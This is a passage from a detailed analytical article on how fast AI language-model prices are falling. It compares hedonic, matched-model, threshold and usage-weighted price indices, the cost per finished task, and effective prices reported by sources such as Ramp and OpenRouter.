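| Twenty draws per model (chosen in advance) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Best estimates taken as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

The figures are yearly falls in the log of the index, with 95% intervals, so a negative figure means a rise. In the bottom row, the fall shrinks from 59% a year to 32%. In the top row, the change is smaller, and the interval for that change includes zero.

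Revising a capability scale can change the measured rate of price decline even if the models keep the same order, because the regression uses the distances between them. Suppose a cheap model costs $1 and an expensive one $4 in the same month, and the scale puts them two points apart. One point of capability is then worth ln 4 / 2, or 0.69 in log price. If the average model improves by one point over the next year at unchanged prices, the log price index falls by 0.69. Now suppose a revised scale keeps the same order but puts the two models four points apart, while the average improvement is still one point. Each point is then worth only 0.35, so the index falls half as fast. Much the same happened in Zhu's data. When Zhu removed the flagged anchors and took best estimates as exact, the average improvement rose only slightly, from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations, while the median β fell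 from 1.00 to 0.48.

This also makes agreement with other capability measures less reassuring. Zhu's scale has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the Epoch Capabilities Index across 504 models, but that figure compares only the order of the models. Two teams could rank every model identically and still publish price indices that differ by a factor of two.

The shorter list of anchors is not clearly better. Two of the four remaining anchors are mathematics tests, and on each, at least half of the leading models came within five percentage points of a perfect score during the period. Removing the flagged tests also removes most of the scale's evidence on general knowledge and science. The range from 0.34 to 0.89 reflects what the data can support more fairly than any single cell of the table, though it omits the sampling error around each figure.

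### One month from a different source

Zhu's first public version, from August 2026, put the hedonic rate at 0.73 a year. It covered one more month than the November version, and the extra month accounts for the difference between the two rates.

Zhu took prices up to July 2026 from archived web pages and prices for August from live ones, which listed a different set of models under different labels. Of July's 295 listings, 286 disappeared in August, and 233 of August's 242 were new to the index. Among the 203 models with a price in both months under any label, the median price change was zero, and 72% kept the same price. Yet the two rates imply that the log index fell by almost 0.4 that month, more than the largest step in the main series, which was in September 2025. Nearly all of that fall must be due to the change of source.

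| | August 2026 version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Last month included | August 2026 | July 2026 |
| Matched-model fall, logs per year | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Hedonic fall, logs per year | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Share of the fall that matched models miss | 87% | 86% |
| Slowdown without the flagged anchors | 0.49 | 0.17, 0.40 or 0.51, depending on the treatment of error |

The share in the fourth row, which Zhu's August abstract presents as a main result, hardly changed because both rates fell together. The share alone therefore doesn't show how much the estimates changed. The November version also withdraws a claim about the price of a completed task.

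Zhu dropped August after seeing how far the index had moved, overriding a rule set beforehand. The correction is convincing because it rests on prices that did not change and it made the headline less dramatic, though choosing a period after seeing the results is usually a reason for suspicion. Zhu also reports the 0.73 alongside the corrected figure.

### The OECD's index and Du's price tiers

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has its own quality-adjusted price index. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the research behind it. According to Zhu, the paper's aggregate index for text, image and audio models fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, which is 0.88 a year in logs, or 58% a year. A later OECD policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, reports a fall of nearly 80% for language models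 alone between January 2024 and April 2026. Over 27 months, that is about 0.7 a year in logs, or a fall of roughly half each year. The two figures cover different products, so they don't show that the fall slowed down.

Both rates are in the upper part of Zhu's range, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems. The OECD's methodological note *AIKoD data* describes a quality score that averages several benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, which are the kind of tests Zhu flagged. If contamination inflates newer models' scores, the OECD's index will also fall too fast.

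The note also describes an adjustment for reasoning models, whose providers charge for intermediate text that the customer may not see. According to the note, the OECD multiplies these models' output price by the ratio of final output tokens to all output tokens, including reasoning. For a model that produces 1,000 answer tokens and 4,000 reasoning tokens, the ratio is 0.2, which would cut the output price to a fifth when the adjustment is meant to raise it. The documentation may have the ratio upside down. If the calculation used the ratio as written, the index would overstate the fall in prices as reasoning models spread.

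Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, took a simpler approach, sorting models into three tiers by market position and input price. Du fitted an exponential decline to each tier, using 60 launch prices and other milestones from 2020 to 2026.

| Tier | Stated input price per million tokens | Observations | Halving time | Yearly fall | Share of price variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
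| Economy | Under $0.50 | 23 | 1.10 years | 47% | 19% |
| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 25 | 1.55 years | 36% | 31% |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 12 | 3.59 years | 18% | 3% |

Du's series does not adjust for quality. It tracks what sellers charge each year for cheap, mid-range and top models. Top-tier prices show almost no trend because developers replaced their best models with better ones and kept charging premium prices, much as in the example with A, B and C.

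However, the tiers are a poor basis for a rate. A model whose price falls from $6 to $4 leaves the flagship tier, so a price cut can raise the tier's average. Du also doesn't seem to have applied the price bands consistently. The fitted line for the middle tier starts at about $61 in June 2020, when GPT-3 cost $60, although the band stops at $5. Du illustrates the same tier with GPT-4 at $30, but the classification lists GPT-4 as a flagship. The halving times of the cheaper tiers are rough descriptions at best, because there are so few observations and they scatter so widely around each line.

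Du also reports a 600-fold fall, from $60 for GPT-3 in 2020 to $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, or almost fourfold a year. That figure compares the market's original product with one of its cheapest successors. The line through all 60 prices falls only about 41% a year because it includes the higher-priced models that developers launched in between.

### How official statistics price software

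The US consumer price index uses the matched-model approach for software. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists the quality adjustment for computer software and blank media as "none." It makes hedonic adjustments for phones and internet access, and adjusts computer prices for the cost of improvements.

Barbarino and colleagues argue that this treatment of software is becoming less reliable. When a publisher sold a new boxed version every few years, shops discounted the old one, and the index could record the improvement. A subscription has no old version to discount, because the publisher keeps updating the same product. If it adds an AI assistant and raises the monthly fee, the index records only a price rise. Part of the higher fee may also pay for heavier use of the assistant, which is an increase in consumption rather than in price.

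Official software prices have been rising. Axios' *What the rise in flash drives tells us about inflation (and AI)* (2026) reported a record 14.5% increase in the year to May 2026, after 25 years of mostly falling prices. The Richmond Fed gives the same figure for the related index of consumer spending and calls it the highest since the series began in 1977. This doesn't contradict Zhu, because the category covers software that households buy, plus flash drives and blank discs, but not the tokens that businesses buy from AI developers. Memory chips became scarce as companies built data centres, and Barbarino and colleagues estimate that storage products caused between a tenth and a quarter of the rise from November 2025 to March 2026.

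They also tried to adjust for improvements in AI. They compared successive versions of three model families on a range of benchmarks and found that scores rose by an average of 39.4% over those four months. Software prices had risen at an annualised rate of 73% including storage, or 52% without it. The 52% rate falls to 22% if a quarter of the benchmark gain reached ordinary software, and to 1% if half did.

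Barbarino and colleagues had no measurement of what share of the gain consumers received, so the exercise shows how much the rate could depend on that share, not what the true rate was. The 39.4% is also hard to interpret because the same ten-point rise counts as a larger gain when the starting score is lower. A rise from 10% to 20% counts as a gain of 100%, while one from 80% to 90% counts as 12.5%. An agency that used benchmarks in this way would face a cruder form of the difficulty with distances that Zhu found. Zhu recommends that any official index of this kind be published with its range across different treatments of error.

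### The whole market and its cheapest model

An index of the whole market and a threshold trend would differ even with perfect data. If ten equally capable models are on sale and the cheapest halves in price while the others stay the same, the threshold price falls by 50%, but an index that gives each model equal weight falls by about 7%.

Which figure to use depends on the purpose. If businesses' spending on AI models rises from $100 million to $150 million in a year, Zhu's matched-model index implies that they bought about 61% more AI. The hedonic index implies that they bought two and a half times as much. Roodman's thirteenfold fall would imply almost twenty times as much, which could be right only if every buyer had kept switching to the cheapest option. An index for this purpose should ideally weight each model by what customers spend on it. Zhu could test weights only on a small subset,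 where weighting by usage made the fall steeper.

Zhu also calculated the lowest price in each month among models above a fixed capability, which is close to the threshold method. For models above the median capability of January 2025, that price fell by 0.46 a year in logs, or 37%. For models above the 75th percentile, it fell by 0.84, or 57%. The price fell faster at the higher threshold, as it did for Gundlach and colleagues. The 0.84 estimate is imprecise because only about seven models were above the higher threshold at the start, and small changes in estimated capability affect which models are included. Across the 20 sets of draws, the estimate ranges from 0.22 to 1.45.

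Both rates are within the range of Zhu's hedonic estimates and far below the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' headline range, which is a fivefold yearly fall, or 1.61 in logs. Choosing the cheapest model therefore does not fully explain why threshold studies find such rapid declines. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the period studied, since Zhu's window begins in January 2025 and includes the flat months of 2026. Another part may come from how the two methods treat models that leave the market. Zhu's monthly minimum rises if the cheapest listing disappears, but a record of the lowest price to date does not.

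## Is a finished task getting cheaper?

Most of the rates so far describe the price of tokens or of a whole test. The expected cost of a finished task also allows for the attempts that fail:

cost per finished task = (price per token × tokens per attempt) ÷ success rate

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so the formula divides by the success rate. The last row of this table adds $1 per attempt for a person to check it, because spotting a failure often costs money too. Both models are fictional.

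| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $5.00 | $2.00 |
| Tokens per attempt | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost of one attempt | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Success rate | 40% | 80% |
| Cost per finished task | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Cost per finished task, with checking | $2.75 | $1.50 |

An attempt by the newer model costs twice as much because the model reasons for longer, but it also succeeds twice as often, so a finished task still costs $0.25 before checking. With checking included, the cost falls by 45%, to $1.50, because there are fewer failed attempts to check. Cheaper tokens would add little to that saving. If the newer model's attempts cost one-thirteenth as much, the cost with checking would drop only to $1.27.

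A reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article argued that real work also needs retries, checks and a person to approve the result, so its price should fall much more slowly than the price of a benchmark score. The reader gave no data, but the argument is arithmetically sound wherever checking costs more than the model does.

Dividing by the success rate also assumes that failures are random. If a model gets the same 80% of tasks right every time and the other 20% wrong every time, retrying will never finish those 20%. Erol and colleagues dealt with this by including a human expert's fee, and most other trackers avoid it by measuring the cost of reaching a score on a whole test.

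### A thirteenfold fall on five benchmarks

Roodman's report, written with Luke Emberson, prices a score this way on five benchmarks in mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. For each benchmark, they worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates since 2023. Because the score stays fixed, the cost per question and the cost per correct answer fall at the same rate.

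Zhu describes a search for the cheapest way to reach a given score across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. A reasoning setting controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers, and a token budget limits how much it can write. One model can therefore provide several points on the cost frontier. Suppose a model scores 60% for one cent a question on its low setting and 80% for ten cents on its high setting. The low setting could be the cheapest way to score 60% even if another model scores 80% for five cents.

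Roodman and Bye illustrate the result with a 75% score on GPQA Diamond. They estimate that OpenAI's o3 could reach it for $0.30 a question, and that GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for $0.0004 just under 18 months later, a 725-fold fall. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing faster than the rate of Moore's Law* gives the threshold as 81.25%. The two figures are probably the same threshold with and without a correction for guessing. On a test with four options, a model that knows 75% of the answers and guesses the rest should get a quarter of its guesses right, for a total of 81.25%.

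The example's starting date is less secure. Roodman and Bye date o3 to 31 January 2025, which is when OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini. The full o3 came out in April. A 725-fold fall is more than 80-fold a year if it began in January and close to 200-fold if it began in April. Either rate is far above the average of 13, and even above the average for newly reached scores:

| | Fall per quarter | Yearly factor |
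|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13 |
| Game-based puzzles | 39–43% | 7–10 |
| Mathematics problems | 50–52% | 16–19 |
| Any score, when first reached | 66% | 75 |
| Any score, two years later | 32% | 4.7 |

Roodman and Bye give no confidence interval for the thirteenfold rate in their summary, and they advise readers not to treat their numbers as exact. The spread between subjects can serve as a rough substitute for an interval, since the rate for games alone is about half the rate for mathematics alone.

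The period counted also affects the total fall. Roodman and Bye write that prices have fallen thirteenfold a year for five years, but they measured only the last three and describe the earlier evidence as coarser. Tom's Hardware reports that the part before 2023 is extrapolated from the later trend and outside research. At this rate, prices fall about 2,200-fold in three years and about 370,000-fold in five. The fall "by hundreds of thousands of times" in the Tom's Hardware article therefore depends on including the two years with the weakest data.

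### Why new scores get cheaper fastest

The last two rows of the table help explain why threshold studies disagree. If the fall in price slowed steadily from 66% to 32% a quarter, a newly reached score would become about 350 times cheaper in its first two years. It would become only 22 times cheaper in the next two, at a rate of 4.7-fold a year. A study's average rate therefore depends on how old its scores are. Gundlach and colleagues found a 31-fold yearly fall among high scores on GPQA Diamond and a 1.7-fold fall among low ones, and the age of the scores seems to explain much of the difference. However, the pattern is pronounced in only three of the five benchmarks, according to *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, a Hindustan Times opinion article about the report.

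This slowdown depends on how long ago a model first reached the score, not on the calendar year. If the pattern holds, the cost of matching a score first reached in 2027 will also fall steeply at first.

Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If this is right, the early fall in price partly reflects shrinking profit margins, and the cost of producing the answers fell more slowly. Nils Lehr, another commenter on their article, raised the opposite problem, asking whether investors are covering losses on AI services.

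Sellers' losses affect the rate at which prices fall only if they grow relative to costs. Suppose sellers charged 50% more than their costs at the start of a three-year period and only half of their costs at the end. Even that extreme swing would, on its own, lower prices threefold, or about 1.4-fold a year. A thirteenfold yearly fall in price would still require costs to fall about ninefold a year.

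A more serious weakness is that the method selects models for doing well on the test. At each date, it keeps the cheapest option that reaches the score, and that option is more likely than most to have had a lucky run or to have been trained with the benchmark in mind. The more models and settings the researchers try, the more likely such a case is to set the price. According to Hindustan Times, the report discusses training aimed at benchmarks, and such training can't explain the whole decline. That is plausible for a fall of this size, but it doesn't show how much slower the decline would be on tasks that developers had not prepared for.

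### Zhu's price per task

Zhu tried to measure the cost of a task across the whole market by combining posted prices with token counts from Artificial Analysis to get a price per task, then applying the same hedonic regression used for the token price. The three versions differ in how many months each regression covers, and those covering more months take longer to produce a first result.

| Months in each regression | Period | Yearly change in log price | Equivalent change in price |
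|---|---|---|---|
| All months at once | April 2025 to July 2026 | +0.31 (−0.61 to +1.45) | 36% rise |
| 7 | September 2025 to July 2026 | +0.79 (−0.16 to +1.75) | 120% rise |
| 13 | March to July 2026 | −0.48 (−1.45 to +0.62) | 38% fall |

Every interval includes zero, and the three estimates differ in whether they show the price rising or falling. The bottom row is the version Zhu chose in advance, and it extends four months of data to a full year. The log price fell by about 0.16 over those four months. Zhu concludes that the data do not establish a decline.

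Taken at face value, the intervals also exclude Roodman's rate. A thirteenfold yearly fall is 2.56 in logs, while the largest fall in the table's three intervals is 1.45, or about fourfold. But Zhu averaged over the models on sale, while Roodman followed the cheapest, so both rates could be right.

Zhu's sample also contains few of the models that Roodman's result depends on. Between April 2025 and July 2026, 87 models were on Roodman's cost frontier at some point, and Zhu has per-task prices for only 14 of them. If each month that a model spent on the frontier is counted separately, the overlap is 54 out of 578, or 9%. If cheap new models drove down the price of a given score, most of them are missing from Zhu's series.

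The token counts are another problem. Artificial Analysis measured them once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied each model's count to every earlier month. About two thirds of the observations therefore combine an old price with a later token count. Suppose a model used 10,000 tokens per task in 2025 and an update cut this to 5,000 by the summer of 2026. At an unchanged token price, its cost per task would have halved, but Zhu's series would show no change. Models that were no longer on Artificial Analysis's pages when Zhu collected the counts are also missing a count. Zhu recommends measuring token use every month, which would fix both problems for future data but not for past data.

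### The price of the newest results

Both Roodman and Zhu hold performance constant. The cost of a given level of performance can fall while the cost of the best available performance rises, because developers may reach new results by spending more on each answer. Gundlach and colleagues write that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models. For example, on the circuit questions that Zhang and colleagues priced, the first model to score 90% cost 33 times as much to run as the first to score 70% had six months earlier, although both scores later became much cheaper to reach.

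In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed measuring an agent's hourly cost, which is the cost of attempting a task at the agent's 50% time horizon divided by the hours a skilled person would need for the same task. If horizons and the cost of an attempt both triple each year, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost of an attempt grows faster than the horizon, the best agents become less competitive with people even as they take on longer tasks.

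METR's total spending on its tests can't be used to tell whether a finished task is getting cheaper. METR told Ord that it runs each agent until performance stops improving, sometimes spending just enough to get there and sometimes many times more. Ord instead used a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5, which plots the time horizon each agent reaches against the money spent on a task. If an agent reaches horizon T(C) by spending C, its hourly cost is C/T(C). This is lowest where spending 1% more makes the horizon 1% longer, which Ord calls the sweet spot. Beyond it, each extra dollar adds less to the horizon. Ord marks the start of the plateau where 10% more spending adds only 1%, a cut-off Ord accepts is somewhat arbitrary.

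| Worker | Point on the chart | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of the plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Two-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | 90-minute tasks, its full horizon | $350 |
| Software engineer | Lowest rate | $120 |

At these rates, an attempt by GPT-5 costs about $10 on a 45-minute task and $240 on a two-hour task, about 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. Half of the attempts fail at the 50% horizon, so by the formula for a finished task, GPT-5's two-hour work costs $480, or $240 per hour, twice the engineer's rate.

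Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and infers that METR's trend partly reflects growing spending on computation. The correlation is evidence about differences between models, but Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date and lists this as a gap in the analysis. In the table, however, GPT-5, which came out four months after o3, cost about a third as much per hour on two-hour tasks as o3 did on 90-minute tasks.

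The OpenAI prices are also doubtful. On METR's page, they appeared to still be estimates based on the costs of an earlier model, o1, and Ord suspects the true costs are several times lower. A later METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars and includes more models, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest, but longer horizons are still linked to heavier token use.

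### Does training or thinking time produce the gains?

Ord's second argument for expecting high running costs concerns reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve reasoning models. A model practises on problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI's reply to Ord, summarises his argument that reinforcement learning helps mainly by enabling a model to make good use of longer outputs, so users have to pay for those outputs to get the benefit. A developer can spread the one-time cost of training over all its customers, but the cost of a long answer recurs with every use.

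Ord used two charts that OpenAI published with o1 to compare the effects of more computation for answering and for reinforcement learning. On the AIME mathematics competition, a 100-fold increase in computation for answering raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. The same increase for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. Ord took the slope for training to be half the slope for answering, so matching the 60-point gain through training would take two successive 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times the computation.

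The 10,000 figure is sensitive to rounding, since at 33 points per hundredfold increase, a 60-point gain would take about 4,300 times the computation. Epoch AI raises more fundamental objections. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, the slopes come from a handful of points, and the efficiency of reinforcement learning depends on the algorithm. In one study it cites, a newer training method had more than twice the slope of an older one on comparable benchmarks, though with far less computation than o1 used. Developers also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of their budgets.

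Epoch AI accepts much of Ord's account. It agrees that when a model can already solve a task with more computation, spending on longer answers often appears more efficient than spending on more training. It also agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, which raise the cost. They disagree mostly about how long the cost stays high.

### How long does a new ability stay expensive?

Epoch AI points out that every model in Ord's comparison was among the best at its release. The comparison can therefore show what a new ability costs at first, but not what it costs a year later. Developers can lower that cost by training a smaller model on a larger one's reasoning, making each token cheaper to produce, or teaching a model to reason more briefly. Anthropic shortened its models' reasoning between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

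Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, its own set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached that score with about 5 million tokens on a low reasoning setting. The cost of reaching it fell only about threefold, a pace of about fivefold per year. The newer model's tokens must therefore have been nearly three times as expensive, so a buyer who looked only at token prices would have seen an increase.

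That is one pair of models, chosen as an illustration. Epoch AI put the general trend "very roughly" at a fivefold to tenfold fall each year, and called its own 2025 study poor evidence because the study left out reasoning models and was unusually exposed to contamination. Roodman's estimate, published seven months later, is slightly higher, at thirteenfold.

Combining these rates with Ord's figures gives an estimate of how long a new ability stays too expensive to use. If a finished task first costs R times what a person charges, and the cost then falls by a factor of F each year, it matches the person's charge after ln R / ln F years. By Ord's calculation, an attempt by o3 at a 90-minute task cost $525, so a finished task cost $1,050 on average, compared with $180 for an engineer, which makes R about 5.8. The cost would match the engineer's after 13 months if it fell fivefold a year, and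 after 8 months if it fell thirteenfold. If o3's true cost was a third of Ord's figure, the wait would be five months at the slower rate and three at the faster.

On these numbers, Epoch AI is right that the burden is temporary for any given task. Ord forecast that practical use would fall further and further behind METR's trend, and that could still happen if R keeps rising. If R doubled each year, the delay would grow by about five months a year with costs falling fivefold annually, or three months with costs falling thirteenfold. But the comparison of o3 with GPT-5 shows that Ord's data do not establish that R is rising.

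The calculation also takes its rates of decline from exam questions and puzzles, and agents' work may not get cheaper as quickly. Epoch AI warns that models below a certain size probably lack general ability as agents, however well their developers train them. It adds that small models trained on the outputs of larger ones seem more brittle and tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. The estimate closest to agents' work so far is the one by Gundlach and colleagues for software engineering, which has a very wide interval. At the fast end, a 32-fold yearly fall, o3's task would cost no more than the engineer's work after about six months, but at the slow end costs rise, so the task would never become that cheap.

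## What do usage and spending data add?

Two companies using the same model at the same list price can pay quite different amounts per token because of private contracts and batch discounts. Zhu could not include these because they don't appear in the public record. If the discounts grew between January 2025 and July 2026, the prices buyers paid fell faster than Zhu's indices.

The discount on cached text can make an even bigger difference. Suppose a model's input costs $5 per million tokens, or $0.50 if the text is in the cache. A company that draws 20% of its input from the cache pays $4.10 per million on average, and one that draws 80% pays $1.40.

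Providers can also change the price of cached input separately. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, reported that Anthropic cut this price by 75% when it launched Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. An index that blends only the ordinary input and output prices, as Zhu's does, would miss that cut.

List prices show which models are on sale but not which ones people buy. When buyers switch models, the effective price can change even if list prices stay the same.

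### Two models whose prices never change

Suppose a market offers a large model at $10 per million tokens and a small one at $2, and neither price changes. Buyers use 100 million tokens a month, shifting from mostly the large model in January to mostly the small one by June.

| | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on the large model | 80 million | 30 million | |
| Tokens on the small model | 20 million | 70 million | |
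| Total spending | $840 | $440 | −48% |
| Average price, January's basket | $8.40 | $8.40 | 0% |
| Average price, each month's own basket | $8.40 | $4.40 | −48% |
| Average price, weighted by spending | $9.62 | $7.45 | −23% |

A fixed-basket average keeps January's quantities and applies each month's prices to them, so here it doesn't move. A current-basket average uses whatever people bought that month. It equals total spending divided by total tokens, which is the effective price, and it falls by 48% although nobody repriced anything. (Economists also call the Paasche index "current-weighted", but that index applies both months' prices to June's purchases, so it would not move here either.)

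The buyers do save money, but they now get most of their output from a smaller model. If they had shifted toward a larger model instead, the effective price would have nearly doubled, again with no change in any list price.

Now suppose the small model's price also halves, to $1, by June, so the effective price drops to $3.70. How much of the fall comes from the price cut depends on which month's basket the tracker uses. The cut lowers the cost of January's basket by only 2%, because few people used the small model then, but lowers the cost of June's basket by 16%. Either basket is a legitimate choice, and substitution accounts for the rest of the fall in both cases. To calculate either figure, a tracker needs each model's share of use as well as its price.

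### What US businesses paid in 2026

Ramp, a platform that businesses use to manage their spending, has data on both token use and spending for some of its customers. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put the effective price for US businesses at $0.68 per million tokens in early September 2026, down 41% from $1.15 in March. Prices peaked for the year in March, so measuring from any other month in 2026 would show a smaller fall, and the 41% is a poor basis for a yearly rate.

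Over part of that period, buyers also moved away from the most expensive models. The share of tokens going to frontier models, which Ramp defines by families such as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol, fell from 53% in early August to 45% in September. But that was still higher than the share at the start of July, so a move away from frontier models can't explain any fall in price between early July and September, or the whole fall since March.

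In *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the fall to both price cuts and a shift to cheaper models. OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80%, and Anthropic had also announced price cuts. Many businesses were setting cheaper models as the default for their staff.

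Ramp's figures don't show exactly how much of the fall in average price came from the move from frontier to standard models, but they do put an upper limit on it. If prices within each tier had stayed the same in August and standard models had been free, the average price would have fallen by 15%, in proportion to the frontier share, which fell from 53% to 45%. If frontier models had cost five times as much as standard ones, the fall would have been 10%. Over about the same weeks, Anthropic's effective price fell by 22% and OpenAI's by 38%. The move between tiers can't account for all of that unless it was much larger at each company than in the market as a whole.

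The Luna price cut can't easily account for all of the fall either. With buyers' choices unchanged, an 80% cut in one model's price would lower OpenAI's average price by 38% only if that model had brought in almost half of OpenAI's revenue from these customers, which is unlikely for a low-priced model. Some mixture of list-price cuts, substitution and heavier caching must have produced the fall, and a more precise answer would require each model's share of tokens over time.

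An earlier Ramp report, *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, can be used to estimate how far effective prices are from list prices. Anthropic's Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the dollars they spent, so its buyers paid 1.9 times Anthropic's average price per token. That average was around $1 per million tokens during the summer, which puts Fable 5 at about $2, while Ramp gives its list price as roughly $10. A gap that large would make sense if most of the tokens were cached input.

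OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 25% of the company's tokens but only 23% of spending on its models. These customers therefore paid slightly less per token for Sol than for OpenAI's other models on average, a difference that can't be inferred from the list prices.

### The average token and the average dollar

A tracker with usage data still has to choose how to weight the models. The Grid, a company that publishes indices of AI prices, weights them by spending. Its *Basket Unit Cost* (2026) starts from the 50 most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter and keeps those that make up 95% of spending over the previous 14 days. It uses their list prices, with three input tokens for every output token. On 22 October 2026 the basket held 23 models, and its average price was $5.11 per million tokens.

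The Grid also published that day's totals of $32.0 million in spending at list prices and 28.1 trillion tokens, which work out to $1.14 per million tokens. Both this figure and the $5.11 average cover much the same purchases, but the $5.11 weights each model's price by spending, while the $1.14 weights it by tokens. An expensive model takes a larger share of spending than of tokens, so weighting by spending always gives the higher figure. The choice of weights can also change the trend, as in the two-model example, where the spend-weighted average fell by 23% and the effective price by 48%.

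The Grid's series rose 8.9% in the week before 22 October. As the company notes, such movements reflect both changes in list prices and shifts in spending between models, so the rise doesn't prove that any seller raised a price.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly the difference between what people pay and what they could pay. It combines list prices with token counts from OpenRouter. During 2025, the average price per million input tokens stayed close to $1, while the average for output tokens moved between about $2 and $4 without a clear trend. Meanwhile, the lowest price of a model as capable as GPT-4 had fallen about a thousandfold in two years.

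Users got most of the benefit through better models rather than lower bills. On the capability index that Demirer and colleagues used, the score of the median token rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 by the end of the year. Prices for closed models, which only the developer and its partners can offer, changed in only 0.9% of weekly observations, weighted by usage, compared with 10.5% for open models. Changes in the effective price of closed models that year must therefore have come mainly from buyers switching between them.

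Demirer and colleagues could not see which tokens were cached, so their average prices are too high. If caching became more common during 2025, the true effective price may have fallen even though their series is flat.

Zhu tested how weighting by usage would change a price index that also adjusts for capability. The test covers the 56 models for which archived OpenRouter pages gave usage in 2025. The table gives the yearly change in the log of each index, with 95% intervals.

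| Index | Unweighted | Weighted by usage |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonic | −1.94 (−2.80 to −1.05) | −3.07 (−4.06 to −1.70) |
| Matched-model | +0.24 (+0.06 to +0.44) | +0.18 (−0.39 to +1.00) |

The hedonic index, which holds capability constant, fell about sevenfold without weights and more than twentyfold with them. The matched-model index, which follows each model's own price, rose by about a quarter without weights. The hedonic index probably fell more with weights because many users chose new models that were cheap for their capability, which gave those models more weight in the index.

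However, the two hedonic intervals overlap widely, and the index for these 56 models fell unusually fast even without weighting. Zhu's main index fell by 0.81 log points from January to December 2025, or about 0.88 a year, which is less than half the unweighted rate for the 56 models. Popular models may have improved faster for their price than the rest, and Zhu also used a different version of the regression for the 56 models. Zhu concludes only that weighting made the fall steeper for these models, and leaves open how much it would change the main result.

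### Did spending rise as tokens got cheaper?

In 2026 several commentators argued that cheaper tokens were leading companies to spend more on AI. Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote in *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills* that total spending on language models had roughly doubled since late 2025, although the price of a token had fallen more than 90% since 2023. He called this an example of the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal. Rogelberg (2026) repeated the claim in the Fortune article *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*.

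The evidence for the doubling was the Silicon Data LLM Token Expenditure Index. In a note to the chart, Slok defines the index as the effective cost of using language models, in dollars per million tokens. Park also gives its value per million tokens, at $0.97 on 1 September 2026. The index therefore measures price, not total spending as its name suggests. The average price paid per token had doubled, probably because buyers had moved to more expensive models. It began to fall shortly after the period Slok's chart covers, and by September it was less than half its summer peak.

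Effective prices can also differ widely between samples. The index's summer peak must have been above $1.94, while Ramp's businesses were paying no more than $1.15 at the time.

Spending probably did rise, based on other evidence. Rogelberg cites analysts at the consulting firm Bain, who found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens used grew by 450%. At half the price and 5.5 times the tokens, spending would be 2.75 times as high. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that in July 2026, applications sending requests through the company's gateway paid 13.6% less per token on average but spent 37% more, so they used about 59% more tokens.

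Neither result shows that the lower price caused the extra use. Businesses were also adopting agents, which use far more tokens per request, and models were becoming capable of more work. Demirer and colleagues estimated the effect of price separately by comparing hosts that changed their prices for the same model on different days, and found an elasticity just above one. With an elasticity of 1.1, for example, a 10% price cut raises use by about 12%, so spending rises by only 1%. Some of that increase in use would come from customers switching hosts, which doesn't raise total use. The estimate covers only the short run, and cheaper tokens could have a larger effect once companies have built new products around them.

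Higher token use also doesn't mean that buyers got more done, since a newer model may need more tokens for the same work. Recorded user sessions could show how common this is. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects real sessions in which people worked with coding agents on their own projects, and records each step the agent took and whether the person or the agent wrote each piece of code. A researcher could use such records to track how much code agents write per million tokens, but the result would depend heavily on the mix of sessions. In most of the sessions, the agent wrote either all of the code or none of it. If more people started using agents to explain code or find faults, the amount of code per token would fall even if the agents were no less efficient.

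### Who the samples leave out

OpenRouter is popular with researchers because its data are public and cover almost every model on sale. But *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that it accounts for just under 1% of language model use or of spending on running the models.

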